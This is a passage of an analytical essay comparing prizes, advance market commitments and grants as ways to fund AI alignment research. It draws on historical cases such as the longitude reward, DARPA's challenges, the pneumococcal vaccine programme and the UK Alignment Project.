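| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1M | 5,169 individuals and teams | Error in predicting hidden film ratings | Won, but Netflix did not use the full winning entry |

### Longitude

In the early eighteenth century, sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude, or east-west position. One method is to compare local time, found from the sun, with a clock that keeps the time at the home port. Every hour of difference is 15 degrees of longitude. The British Parliament offered its full reward of £20,000 for accuracy within half a degree, which is two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, the clock could therefore gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

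According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, Isaac Newton, who advised on the reward for finding longitude at sea, thought that only astronomy could provide the answer. But John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, built a clock that was good enough. The story has become the standard argument for letting anyone enter a prize contest. Newton was still partly right, because astronomers also developed a workable method based on the Moon's position, and many sailors used it for decades because good clocks were expensive.

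Harrison's watch met the standard on voyages to Jamaica and Barbados in the 1760s, but the Board of Longitude, which judged the contest, did not pay him in full. The law also required the method to be practicable and useful, and the Board wanted proof that other craftsmen could copy the watch. The Board paid him £10,000 in 1765 after he explained how the watch worked. Parliament gave him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, after he appealed to the king. Because the Board never formally awarded the full prize, some historians say nobody won it.

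The Board's concern was reasonable, since a watch that only one man could make would not help a navy. But the law did not say how an inventor should prove that others could copy the invention. The Board decided this only after Harrison had done the work, so he faced the hold-up problem.

The longitude reward was also only partly a prize. The Board advanced Harrison more than £4,000 during the decades he worked on his clocks, and he might not have been able to continue without that money.

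### Private spaceflight

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. An insurance policy backed part of the prize money. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan won it in 2004 with funding from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The organisers could check the result by tracking the craft's altitude and comparing the dates of its flights.

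Williams describes this as a demonstration that such a flight was possible, which is different from a product that people can use. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology soon afterwards but did not begin commercial flights until 2023.

The same foundation then joined with Google to offer $30 million for landing a robot on the Moon. The rules were just as clear, but no team had launched by the 2018 deadline, which the organisers had already extended several times. They paid about $5 million for intermediate steps such as testing landing systems and cameras. One former contestant, the Israeli group SpaceIL, reached the Moon in 2019 on a mission that cost about $100 million, but its lander crashed.

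Neither prize came close to covering what its contestants spent. Allen spent more than $20 million to win $10 million, but he was rich, and the project might eventually sell tickets. The lunar teams needed several times as much money and had few likely customers. A precise goal and an easy test are therefore not enough if the prize is small compared with the cost and contestants have no other way to raise money.

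### Driverless cars and software flaws

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert. The best one travelled just over seven miles, and nobody won the prize. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 18 months later. Five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won. A third race in 2007 added traffic and road rules, and DARPA also paid 11 of the teams up to $1 million each in advance.

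Many engineers from these races later worked on Google's driverless cars. Sensors and computers were improving anyway, so it is hard to say how much the races sped up progress. The best evidence is a thesis by Sigurdson (2021), which Kudymowa and colleagues rate highly. Sigurdson used data on more than 1,600 scientists to compare those who took part in the 2005 race with similar ones who did not. Over the following decade, participants had 31% more co-authors a year and worked more often with people from other disciplines. A prize can evidently bring a research community together, but having more co-authors does not necessarily lead to better research.

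DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is closer to alignment research. Teams built systems that used AI to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it knew what the systems should find and could score them automatically. In the 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is good evidence that they could do more than recognise the kind of flaw DARPA creates.

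Teams in the final found more than twice the share of planted flaws found in the semifinal a year earlier. The prize was not the only cause, because the language models inside these systems also improved greatly in that year. DARPA also reduced the contestants' risk by giving some small companies money to take part and paying each of the seven finalists $2 million for reaching the final. AI companies let the teams use their models for free.

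### Winning entries that nobody wanted

Netflix offered $1 million for software that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its existing software did. It published about 100 million ratings and held back others for testing. Contestants could see their scores on half of the hidden ratings, but Netflix decided the winner on the other half, so a team could not win just by adjusting its software until the public score went up.

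Netflix's contest ran almost exactly as planned. A team formed from several rivals reached the goal in 2009 and won the prize. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but its engineers explained in 2012 that the full winning entry was not accurate enough to justify the work of installing it. Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched and depended less on their ratings.

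Netflix got good value for its $1 million prize, which brought it useful methods and a lot of publicity. But the contest's test measured something slightly different from what Netflix needed, the ability to recommend films that people would enjoy.

In 1992, a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, with most of the money depending on sales of at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. Williams describes how Whirlpool won the contest on technical grounds a year later. But the refrigerator was expensive, sales fell short, and Whirlpool never received the prize. The sales condition protected the electricity companies from paying for a product that few people wanted, but Whirlpool had to bear the risk that customers wouldn't buy it. An alignment prize could similarly depend on AI companies adopting the winning method, but an outside team's payment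 would then depend on decisions it could not control.

### How much private money do prizes attract?

Supporters of prizes often argue that contestants spend far more than the prize is worth. Kudymowa and colleagues collected estimates of $2 to $50 in private spending for every dollar of prize money. They had not checked the figures, and their own guess for a typical large prize was $2 to $10.

Even the lower range may be too high, because people are more likely to study prizes that attracted a lot of attention. The estimates also use different methods. For the Ansari X Prize, one estimate is 10 dollars per prize dollar and another is 40. Kudymowa and colleagues include the English farming prizes, saying that developing a machine cost three times the prize. But the figure in Brunt and colleagues compares the prize with the selling price of one machine, not with the cost of developing it.

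The ratio is also a poor guide to how much spending a new prize would attract. Contestants who cared only about the money and judged their chances correctly would together spend no more than about one dollar for each dollar the funder expected to pay. A ratio of 10 means that contestants also wanted something else, such as fame or future customers, or were too optimistic. Kalil (2006), quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, warned that most areas of science are unlikely to attract the companies and wealthy individuals who pay for such teams.

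The sponsor also has costs beyond the prize money. Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, told the consultancy McKinsey that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more to run, including publicity and administration.

### Are the famous prizes typical?

The economic historian Zorina Khan argues in *Inventing Prizes* that the longitude reward and other well-known examples of prizes are potentially misleading, and she draws instead on large samples of inventors in Britain, France and the United States. Famous cases are a biased sample, because a prize that nobody won is easily forgotten.

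Prizes can also fail to attract people who have better options. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, a British society that for a time refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent instead of seeking a prize. In alignment, the more attractive option is a salary at an AI company, so an outside prize may miss many of the most capable people unless they can enter while keeping their jobs.

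The study of farm machinery by Brunt and colleagues partly answers Khan's first objection, because it included losing entries and years without prizes, not just winners. They still found an effect, at least in the rotation years. But one society's contests for ploughs and steam engines are a narrow basis for a general rule, and Kudymowa and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about modern prizes from the result.

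The evidence for recognition prizes is stronger. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study of 405 scientific prizes by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which compared topics that won a prize with similar topics that did not. In the 5–10 years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more researchers entering the field. Part of the difference may be because committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Even so, a funder that wants more people to work on alignment but cannot yet say exactly what they should produce might do well to reward good work once it is done.

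### What the successful prizes had in common

In the clearest successes, the sponsor could test an entry directly and had chosen the test before the contest began. DARPA could watch a vehicle cross a finish line, and Netflix could compare predictions with ratings it had kept secret. The tests were also hard to pass by luck or by tricking the judges. Where the sponsor left part of the standard open, as Parliament did with the longitude prize, people argued for years about what counted as success.

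People who entered the successful contests also had the means to compete. Some contests took only a weekend or a few weeks of work. In the expensive ones, contestants had a rich backer, prospective customers, or money from the sponsor along the way. Several sponsors also allowed for failure by repeating the contest. The farming society offered its gold medal again after a year in which nobody deserved it, and DARPA held a second, successful race after the first failed completely.

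## How does an advance market commitment work, and who would buy alignment?

Economists designed advance market commitments (AMCs) to remove a danger faced by any seller who must spend heavily before making a sale. Once the work is done, the buyer can delay payment, as the Board of Longitude did after John Harrison built his watch. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries that cannot pay much for research.

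### The hold-up problem, step by step

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models a drug company, a poor country, and a donor who buys vaccines on the country's behalf. The company pays for research and a factory before it bargains with the donor over the price.

Suppose the research and the factory cost $500 million, and the factory can then make 200 million doses for $1 each. The donor thinks a dose is worth $5. The doses are worth $1 billion and cost $700 million in total, so the vaccine is worth making. But once the factory exists, the company cannot get its $500 million back by refusing to sell, and it gains from any price above $1. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they will settle on $3, halfway between $1 and $5. The company then earns $400 million above its production costs, $100 million less than it invested. It can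 foresee this loss, so it never makes the investment.

Now suppose the donor signs a contract before the company invests, promising to buy 200 million doses at $4 each. The company earns $600 million above its production costs, which leaves a profit of $100 million after its investment. The donor gets $1 billion worth of vaccine for $800 million. This works only if the donor cannot back out. In the model, the donor locks the money in a fund that can be used only for this purchase. Kremer and colleagues show that if the donor can spend the fund on something else, the simplest kind of AMC gives the company no reason to invest.

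In a typical AMC, the country pays a small part of the price and the donor adds a subsidy. In Williams's example, a country pays $1 for a treatment and sponsors add $15. In return, the company agrees to keep selling at a low price after the fund runs out. Otherwise the country might come to depend on a vaccine it could no longer afford.

### Distant products and nearly finished ones

The right design depends on how close the product is to completion. If nobody has invented it yet, the subsidy has to cover research as well as factories. The donor also has to describe the product years in advance, and a vaccine could meet every technical requirement but still be one nobody wants to use. The country's own payment protects the donor from this, because the donor pays nothing if the country won't pay even its small share. Kremer and colleagues compare this payment to a "kill switch".

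When a vaccine is nearly finished, trials have already shown roughly how well it works, and the donor's main problem is getting the company to build a big enough factory. A simple subsidy per dose does this badly when there is only one supplier. Imagine a $600 million fund that pays $3 a dose. The company would collect the whole fund in 10 years with a factory making 20 million doses a year, or in five years with one making 40 million. If the unspent money earns interest that stays in the fund, the company loses nothing by waiting, so the subsidy gives it no reason to build the larger factory.

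Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying the money to capacity. A company promises to supply a certain amount each year, and its share of the fund depends on how much it promises. A donor that knows enough about costs can do better by choosing the capacity itself and paying only if the company builds it.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first AMC was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review it in *Advance Market Commitments*, but they helped design it, so they are not neutral.

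Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the vaccine alliance GAVI launched the scheme two years later. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine to 73 countries for no more than $3.50 a dose. GAVI expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received this money as an extra payment on its first doses. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased that amount. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly planned to charge $2 a dose.

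By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and GAVI was distributing more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives.

Dividing the $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives about $2,100 per life, but this understates the cost of saving a life through an AMC because it leaves out the basic price of the doses and assumes that none of the children would have received the vaccine without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. They argue that the AMC was still worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it got the vaccine to children sooner, because the vaccine cost only about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved.

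They also compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. GAVI bought both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have received it. This comparison is better evidence than the 700,000 figure because it is an attempt to isolate the effect of the AMC. But it covers only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons.

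Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that a company may refuse a price above its production cost if it has a factory to pay for, or if it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount. A refusal would have led to many deaths. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing, although the exact figure depends on how else donors could have used the savings. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept selling when the price fell to $2.90.

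A more serious limitation for anyone buying alignment research is that the vaccine was almost ready. Rich countries already had a version for the strains common there, and versions for developing countries were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues think that a more distant target might have brought larger benefits, but politicians tend to prefer successes that arrive while they are in office. The pilot therefore shows that an AMC can probably speed up manufacturing, but it is little evidence of whether one can lead to an invention.

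The purchase of Covid-19 vaccines is an example closer to invention. In 2020 the American government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators approved its vaccine. Pfizer succeeded within months, but it had another incentive, because it knew every rich country would want to buy the vaccine.

### The refrigerator that few people bought

Whirlpool probably received some but not all of the $30 million refrigerator prize, although Williams says it never received the prize. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million* reports that the electricity companies planned to pay about $120 for each refrigerator sold, or $30 million for the target of 250,000. *Market Transformation*, Lee and Conger's evaluation of the programme while it was still running, also refers to payments to Whirlpool for individual refrigerators. The prize worked much like an AMC with a single supplier.

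Whirlpool's design used almost 30% less energy than federal standards allowed. The company had said it would charge about the same as for an ordinary model, but Lee and Conger interviewed dealers and found that many charged more. They estimated that the new refrigerators made up about 14% of sales in their category at the shops that carried them, and that the share would have been about 30% if they had been priced the same as ordinary models. Each additional $100 lowered the share by about 10 percentage points. Whirlpool later stopped selling a nearly identical model in the rest of the country, probably because customers were unwilling to pay $1,500 for it, according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refrigerators*.

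The subsidy went to the manufacturer, so dealers could still raise the retail price. The vaccine pilot avoided this by capping the price.

The programme may still have influenced other manufacturers. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer made a refrigerator that used 25% less energy than the standards allowed. By January 1996 more than 75 models did, and they also avoided ozone-damaging chemicals. Lee and Conger credit the programme with some of this. But average efficiency improved by about 5% a year both before and after the programme began, and new regulations were also pushing companies to change their designs.

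### Carbon removal

The largest current AMC outside medicine is for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. It raised its total commitment to $1.8 billion with a second round, announced in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Anthropic is one of the buyers, so at least one AI company already takes part in an AMC.

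By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress* page, the group had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. More than two thirds of that was delivered after November 2025, so deliveries are speeding up, but Frontier warns that some of the contracted tons may never be delivered.

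Frontier adjusts its terms to the maturity of the supplier. It gives early-stage teams about $250,000 to $1.5 million, at least partly upfront, while more mature companies get contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, paid only on delivery. The upfront money helps capable teams that have no cash, and keeping the amount small limits how much Frontier can lose on any one of them.

Frontier has also had to consider who will buy carbon removal when its money runs out. It expects that removing carbon on a useful scale will cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that only government policy can bring about that much spending. In the new round it plans to make 10 to 15 large bets, favouring places where laws are likely to create lasting demand before its contracts end.

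### Why most alignment research does not fit

An AMC needs a product that can be counted and a buyer who wants it. Vaccines, refrigerators and tons of carbon dioxide can be counted, although carbon removal needed new rules for measuring the tons. Much of alignment research can't be, because its main product is knowledge. Economists call knowledge non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. When a team publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every company can use it at almost no cost. Since there is no second unit to buy and no factory to enlarge, a donor who promised to pay for the method would pay only once, as with an ordinary prize.

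One possible unit is an "AI safety credit". A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that is considering an AMC for such credits, but does not explain what a credit would represent. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever removes it, whereas two safety improvements may differ enormously in value, and nobody has a common scale for comparing them.

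The second condition is also hard to meet, because the natural customers for an alignment method are the few companies that build frontier models. They can develop a rival method in-house, or copy the outside team's idea after seeing it. The hold-up problem is therefore severe in alignment, but the usual remedy does not suit most of the work. The few proposals it does suit involve equipment or services. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay about what the OpenAI Foundation should fund, there has been almost no discussion of pull funding for AI safety.

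### Devices that restrict a data centre

Delaney's suggestion of buying devices that limit a data centre to running finished models has the clearest unit to buy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how such a system could work. The operator commits to a record of the computations its chips have done, and trusted computers repeat a random sample of them to check the record. The same system could check that a data centre runs only approved models.

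These devices are closer to completion than a solution to alignment is, but further away than the pneumococcal vaccine was. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could verify limits on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* discusses equipment that copies the data passing between chips. It lists unsolved problems with the optical parts and with manufacturing at scale, and calls for a first demonstration on an existing data centre.

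Most current proposals would pay for the research directly. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in grants for designs and prototypes, and Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a publicly backed research programme in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. That seems right for now, because a donor can hardly set a price per device before anyone knows how many a data centre needs. Frontier's approach suggests funding prototypes with grants first, then making a purchase commitment once one works.

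Suppose a prototype works and donors want 10,000 devices a year. They could set aside $100 million and divide it in proportion to the supply each manufacturer promises, as GAVI did, so a manufacturer promising 2,000 a year would secure $20 million. Buyers would be harder to find, because few operators would pay even a small share of the cost of a device that stops them from training models unless a law or treaty required it.

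Governments are the most likely buyers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends secure facilities for national security work and argues that governments could have them built today. Those facilities are meant to prevent theft of the models, though, which calls for different equipment than verification does. Ammann and Dalrymple hope that companies will want verification hardware because it could protect their intellectual property and make it easier to comply with regulations. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted in *Akash's Shortform*, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It has also committed to research on verification, but none of these potential buyers has promised to buy a device.

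If governments never reach an agreement, a manufacturer that relied on their demand would lose its investment, so it would probably ask donors to carry that risk. Donors could agree to buy the first few thousand devices outright and store them, which would also let an agreement take effect without waiting for a factory. But they would lose the protection of the kill switch and would have to test the devices thoroughly themselves.

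### Audits bought by the model

Audits, in which outsiders inspect a model for dangerous behaviour, are closer to alignment research, and a donor can count them. Demand for audits may be growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside frontier companies. An auditing firm has to hire and train specialists before it has customers, which is the kind of capacity problem that AMCs can solve.

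A donor might promise $500,000 for each of the first 100 audits, or $50 million in total, and ask the AI company to pay another $50,000 per audit. Because the fee would be fixed, auditors would gain from finding cheaper inspection methods, and some of the money would indirectly pay for research.

Auditors would also gain from doing less work. A company that pays for an audit may prefer that the auditor find nothing, whereas a country that pays for a vaccine wants it to prevent disease, so the company's $50,000 would be poor evidence that the audit was good. The donor would need another test, such as occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted fault, like the one in the hidden-trigger contest, and paying only those who find it.

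The contract would have to bind the AI company as well as the donor. An auditor who has hired 20 specialists has little leverage if the company can withdraw access to its models or insist on easier terms. Putting the donor's money in a locked fund would not protect the auditor, who can earn it only by inspecting the company's models.

### Could adoption serve as the market test?

A donor could also pay an outside team when an AI company adopts the team's method. This would give the team a reason to make something practical, and might prevent a repeat of the Netflix Prize, where Netflix never used the full winning entry. A company is unlikely to adopt a useless method, because installing any new method takes engineers' time and computing power and may slow its model.

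But a company may not find the methods the donor wants useful. It would adopt a method that makes its model follow instructions better, because customers will pay for that. It has less reason to adopt one that reveals faults and delays a release, even if the public would benefit more. Sales worked as a test for refrigerators because the people who bought them also used them, whereas most of the people at risk from misaligned AI don't decide whether to adopt an alignment method.

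An adoption test also brings back the hold-up problem. If payment depends on one company, that company can demand a share of the money or delay adoption. Counting adoption by any of several companies would help. If four companies each had a 30% chance of adopting a method and decided independently, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be 76%, but if they all followed the same reasoning, it would still be 30%. The donor would also have to define adoption carefully, since a company could install a monitoring tool and ignore its warnings.

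Making payment depend on adoption would also deter contestants. In the earlier worked example, a $10 million prize attracted eight capable teams and had an 83% chance of producing a solution. If the winner is paid only if a company adopts its method, and there is a 50% chance of that, winning is worth only $5 million on average. Only one team then enters, and the chance of a solution falls to 20%.

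Paying half the prize for passing a technical test and half for adoption would draw five teams, with a 67% chance of a solution. That chance is still substantially lower than with the unconditional prize, so the donor would need a reason to accept it. The split prize would be as likely as the unconditional prize to produce a solution that companies use only if the adoption payment led teams to develop more practical methods, raising the chance of adoption from 50% to about 62%.

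## How well do grants work by comparison?

Prizes and AMCs leave researchers to fund their own attempts. Grantmakers supply that money, but must choose who gets it before seeing any results. We have better evidence on grants than on prizes, partly because many grant programmes keep records of rejected applicants, which researchers can use to estimate roughly what the winners would have done without the money. Most of the best studies come from medicine, energy and defence.

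### Long grants that tolerate failure

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, usually funds a particular project for three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses scientists instead of projects. In the 1990s it supported them for five years at a time, let them change direction, and gave those it dropped about two more years of funding to wind down.

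Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but did not have HHMI's support. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first's. The HHMI scientists went on to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took bigger risks, which fits Manso's theory that experimentation requires tolerance of early failure.

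HHMI picks people it expects to do brilliantly, though, and adjusting for past publications cannot account for everything its selectors noticed. Its scientists probably also had more money. The blog Nintil suggests that the effect is too large to be true and that HHMI's approach probably would not work beyond a small elite.

For alignment, the study supports giving strong researchers years of secure funding and letting them pursue unexpected findings. But the field is young, so few people have a long track record for funders to judge. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years also may not want to wait a decade for results.

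### Small first grants

The US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms in two stages. In 2013 a firm could win up to $150,000 for nine months of work to show that an idea was sound, and then apply for up to $1 million to develop it. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. On average, 11 firms apply and fewer than two win. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so comparing them is close to running a randomized experiment.

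Howell (2017) used this method in *Financing Innovation* and found that a first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The effect was stronger for firms short of money. The grant seems to have worked by paying for a prototype rather than by impressing investors, since Howell found little sign that they treated it as a mark of quality.

A later report covering more than 4,500 firms, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), found that the first grant, of $150,000, also raised a firm's employment by about 19% and its revenue by 15%. It raised patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250% from an average of 12, a gain of about 30. The $1 million grant doubled them from an average of 20, a gain of about 20. The estimate for the larger grant may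 be too high, because too few firms applied for it to allow a comparison at the cutoff, and the winners may have been better firms to begin with.

The benefit also shrank by a fifth with each previous award a firm had won. An alignment funder has little interest in patents or revenue, but it may well face the same choice between new groups and ones it already knows. Howell's results support giving many new groups enough money for a first experiment. They provide less support for the very large grants that some donors now plan, although an experiment on a big model may cost far more than an energy prototype.

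Santoleri and colleagues studied a similar European programme and also found that grants help firms through the money itself. Some firms received an official stamp of quality but no funding, and their performance did not improve. This suggests that a prestigious award may not replace cash for people who cannot afford to do the work.

### Open and narrow topics

The success of grants also depends on how precisely a funder describes what it wants. The US Air Force used to ask small firms for solutions to specific problems, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, where firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need.

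In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her own research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that winning an open competition made a firm more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and produce original patents, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. This was partly because the open competitions attracted newer firms, but openness also helped among firms that entered both kinds.

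This result should worry a prize funder, because a prize has to state its goal in advance. Howell and her co-authors think open competitions work partly because firms know of opportunities the government has not noticed, and alignment researchers often know of failures a funder has not noticed. However, the Air Force paid firms that could also sell to private customers, and some of the measured benefit came from that private market, which most alignment research does not have.

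### The cost of changing subject

Grants attract scientists most easily to topics close to their existing work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when NIH offered grants on topics it had chosen. A topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the response much more than the sum on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

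In a draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers found that NIH had to quadruple the funds on offer, an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference. In the published version, Myers still describes the switching costs as large, but adds that targeted grants may be worth it because they attract more productive scientists.

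Biomedical laboratories are expensive and their heads already have funding, so a mathematician or a doctoral student might switch fields for much less money. Even so, paying established scientists to leave their subjects looks like a poor way to enlarge the field. It should be cheaper to find people whose methods already apply to alignment, or to reach people before they settle on a subject. A prize has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because it offers only a chance of payment to someone who would first have to learn a new field.

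### The Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and invited grant applications from any discipline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project.

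Several of the grants apply methods from older fields to AI alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Both projects draw on expertise their leaders already have. A third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

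The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the contributors:

- AI and cloud companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS).
- Public bodies and research institutes: UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
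- Philanthropies and investors: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that its money does not influence which projects are selected, though this does not settle whether company donors influence research in subtler ways. OpenAI also says that it wants outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own. This is the strongest reason for a company to pay outsiders, because their attempts may succeed where its own all fail together.

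Selection took two stages. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted a short form, including up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Reviewers assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a researcher the institute assigned. Expert reviewers and a board that did not include those helpers made the final assessment, and each contributor could also score proposals by its own criteria.

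The UK government says AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Projects could also get credits to use AI models through the companies' ordinary paid services. These credits let a team run many experiments, but they do not normally give it access to the internals of a company's newest model.

The institute announced the grants in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, so many are probably still running, and it is too early to judge the round by its findings. The same document recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, far less than the five years that HHMI gave its scientists in the 1990s. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026 but later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

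### AI Forge and Schmidt Sciences

AI Forge, the American programme led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, tries to give university researchers company-scale computing and access to companies' models, which they usually lack. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), the programme's manager at DARPA describes a forum where university projects would receive computing and credits for frontier models, and the AI companies would sit on a scientific advisory board.

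NSF lists 15 research challenges in three areas: understanding how models reach decisions, keeping their behaviour within limits, and making them withstand deliberate attack. The agencies drew up the list with eight AI companies and plan to revise it every six months. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. Universities must share their results with the other members, preferably as open-source software. The programme also expects to limit key staff to US citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude many people in American computer science departments. The programme received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute.

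The programme's purpose is national security, so only some of the work is alignment research. But NSF argues for it on the grounds that companies neglect some important problems because solving them brings no immediate sales, and that argument applies to alignment more widely.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for a philanthropic call for proposals, is much closer to alignment. It calls for research to explain and forecast misalignment, tests and remedies that still work in unfamiliar situations, and ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Proposals outside the listed questions are also eligible if they serve the same aims, much like in the Air Force's open competitions.

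Grants can fund work on some of those questions, but prizes cannot. One example is what it means for a system to be misaligned, and how to measure the degree. A funder cannot offer a prize for the least misaligned model until somebody has answered that.

### Judging promise instead of results

Grantmakers' judgement is imperfect but has some value. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better review scores later did better, even among scientists with similar records. Projects scored one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations on average. The study covers only projects that won funding, so it cannot show how many good ones NIH rejected. Many scientists suspect that averaging reviewers' scores favours safe proposals over bold ones that divide opinion.

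Even partial skill in reviewers is valuable. In the earlier worked example, it cut the number of grants needed from 16 to 11. Alignment reviewers probably have a harder job than NIH reviewers, because their field is newer and there is less agreement about what good work looks like.

Grant applications also waste effort. Founders and investors told Howell that an energy application could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If that were typical, the 11 applicants in an average competition would together put in 13 to 26 months of work for each award made. At $10,000 a month, that would cost roughly as much as the $150,000 award, or more. A few interviews cannot establish the average, but unsuccessful grant applicants, like losing prize contestants, do work they aren't paid for. The contestants at least spend their time on research. The Alignment Project sensibly used a short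 first form, which spared most of its rejected applicants the work of writing a full proposal.

People without savings can take part in a grant programme, although usually only through an institution. The Alignment Project required applicants to belong to an organisation and normally paid monthly in arrears, after they had reported progress. An independent researcher may not be able to cover a month's wages as easily as a university can. Waiting a month for payment is still far less demanding than competing for a prize, where contestants have to fund the whole project and will probably never get the money back.

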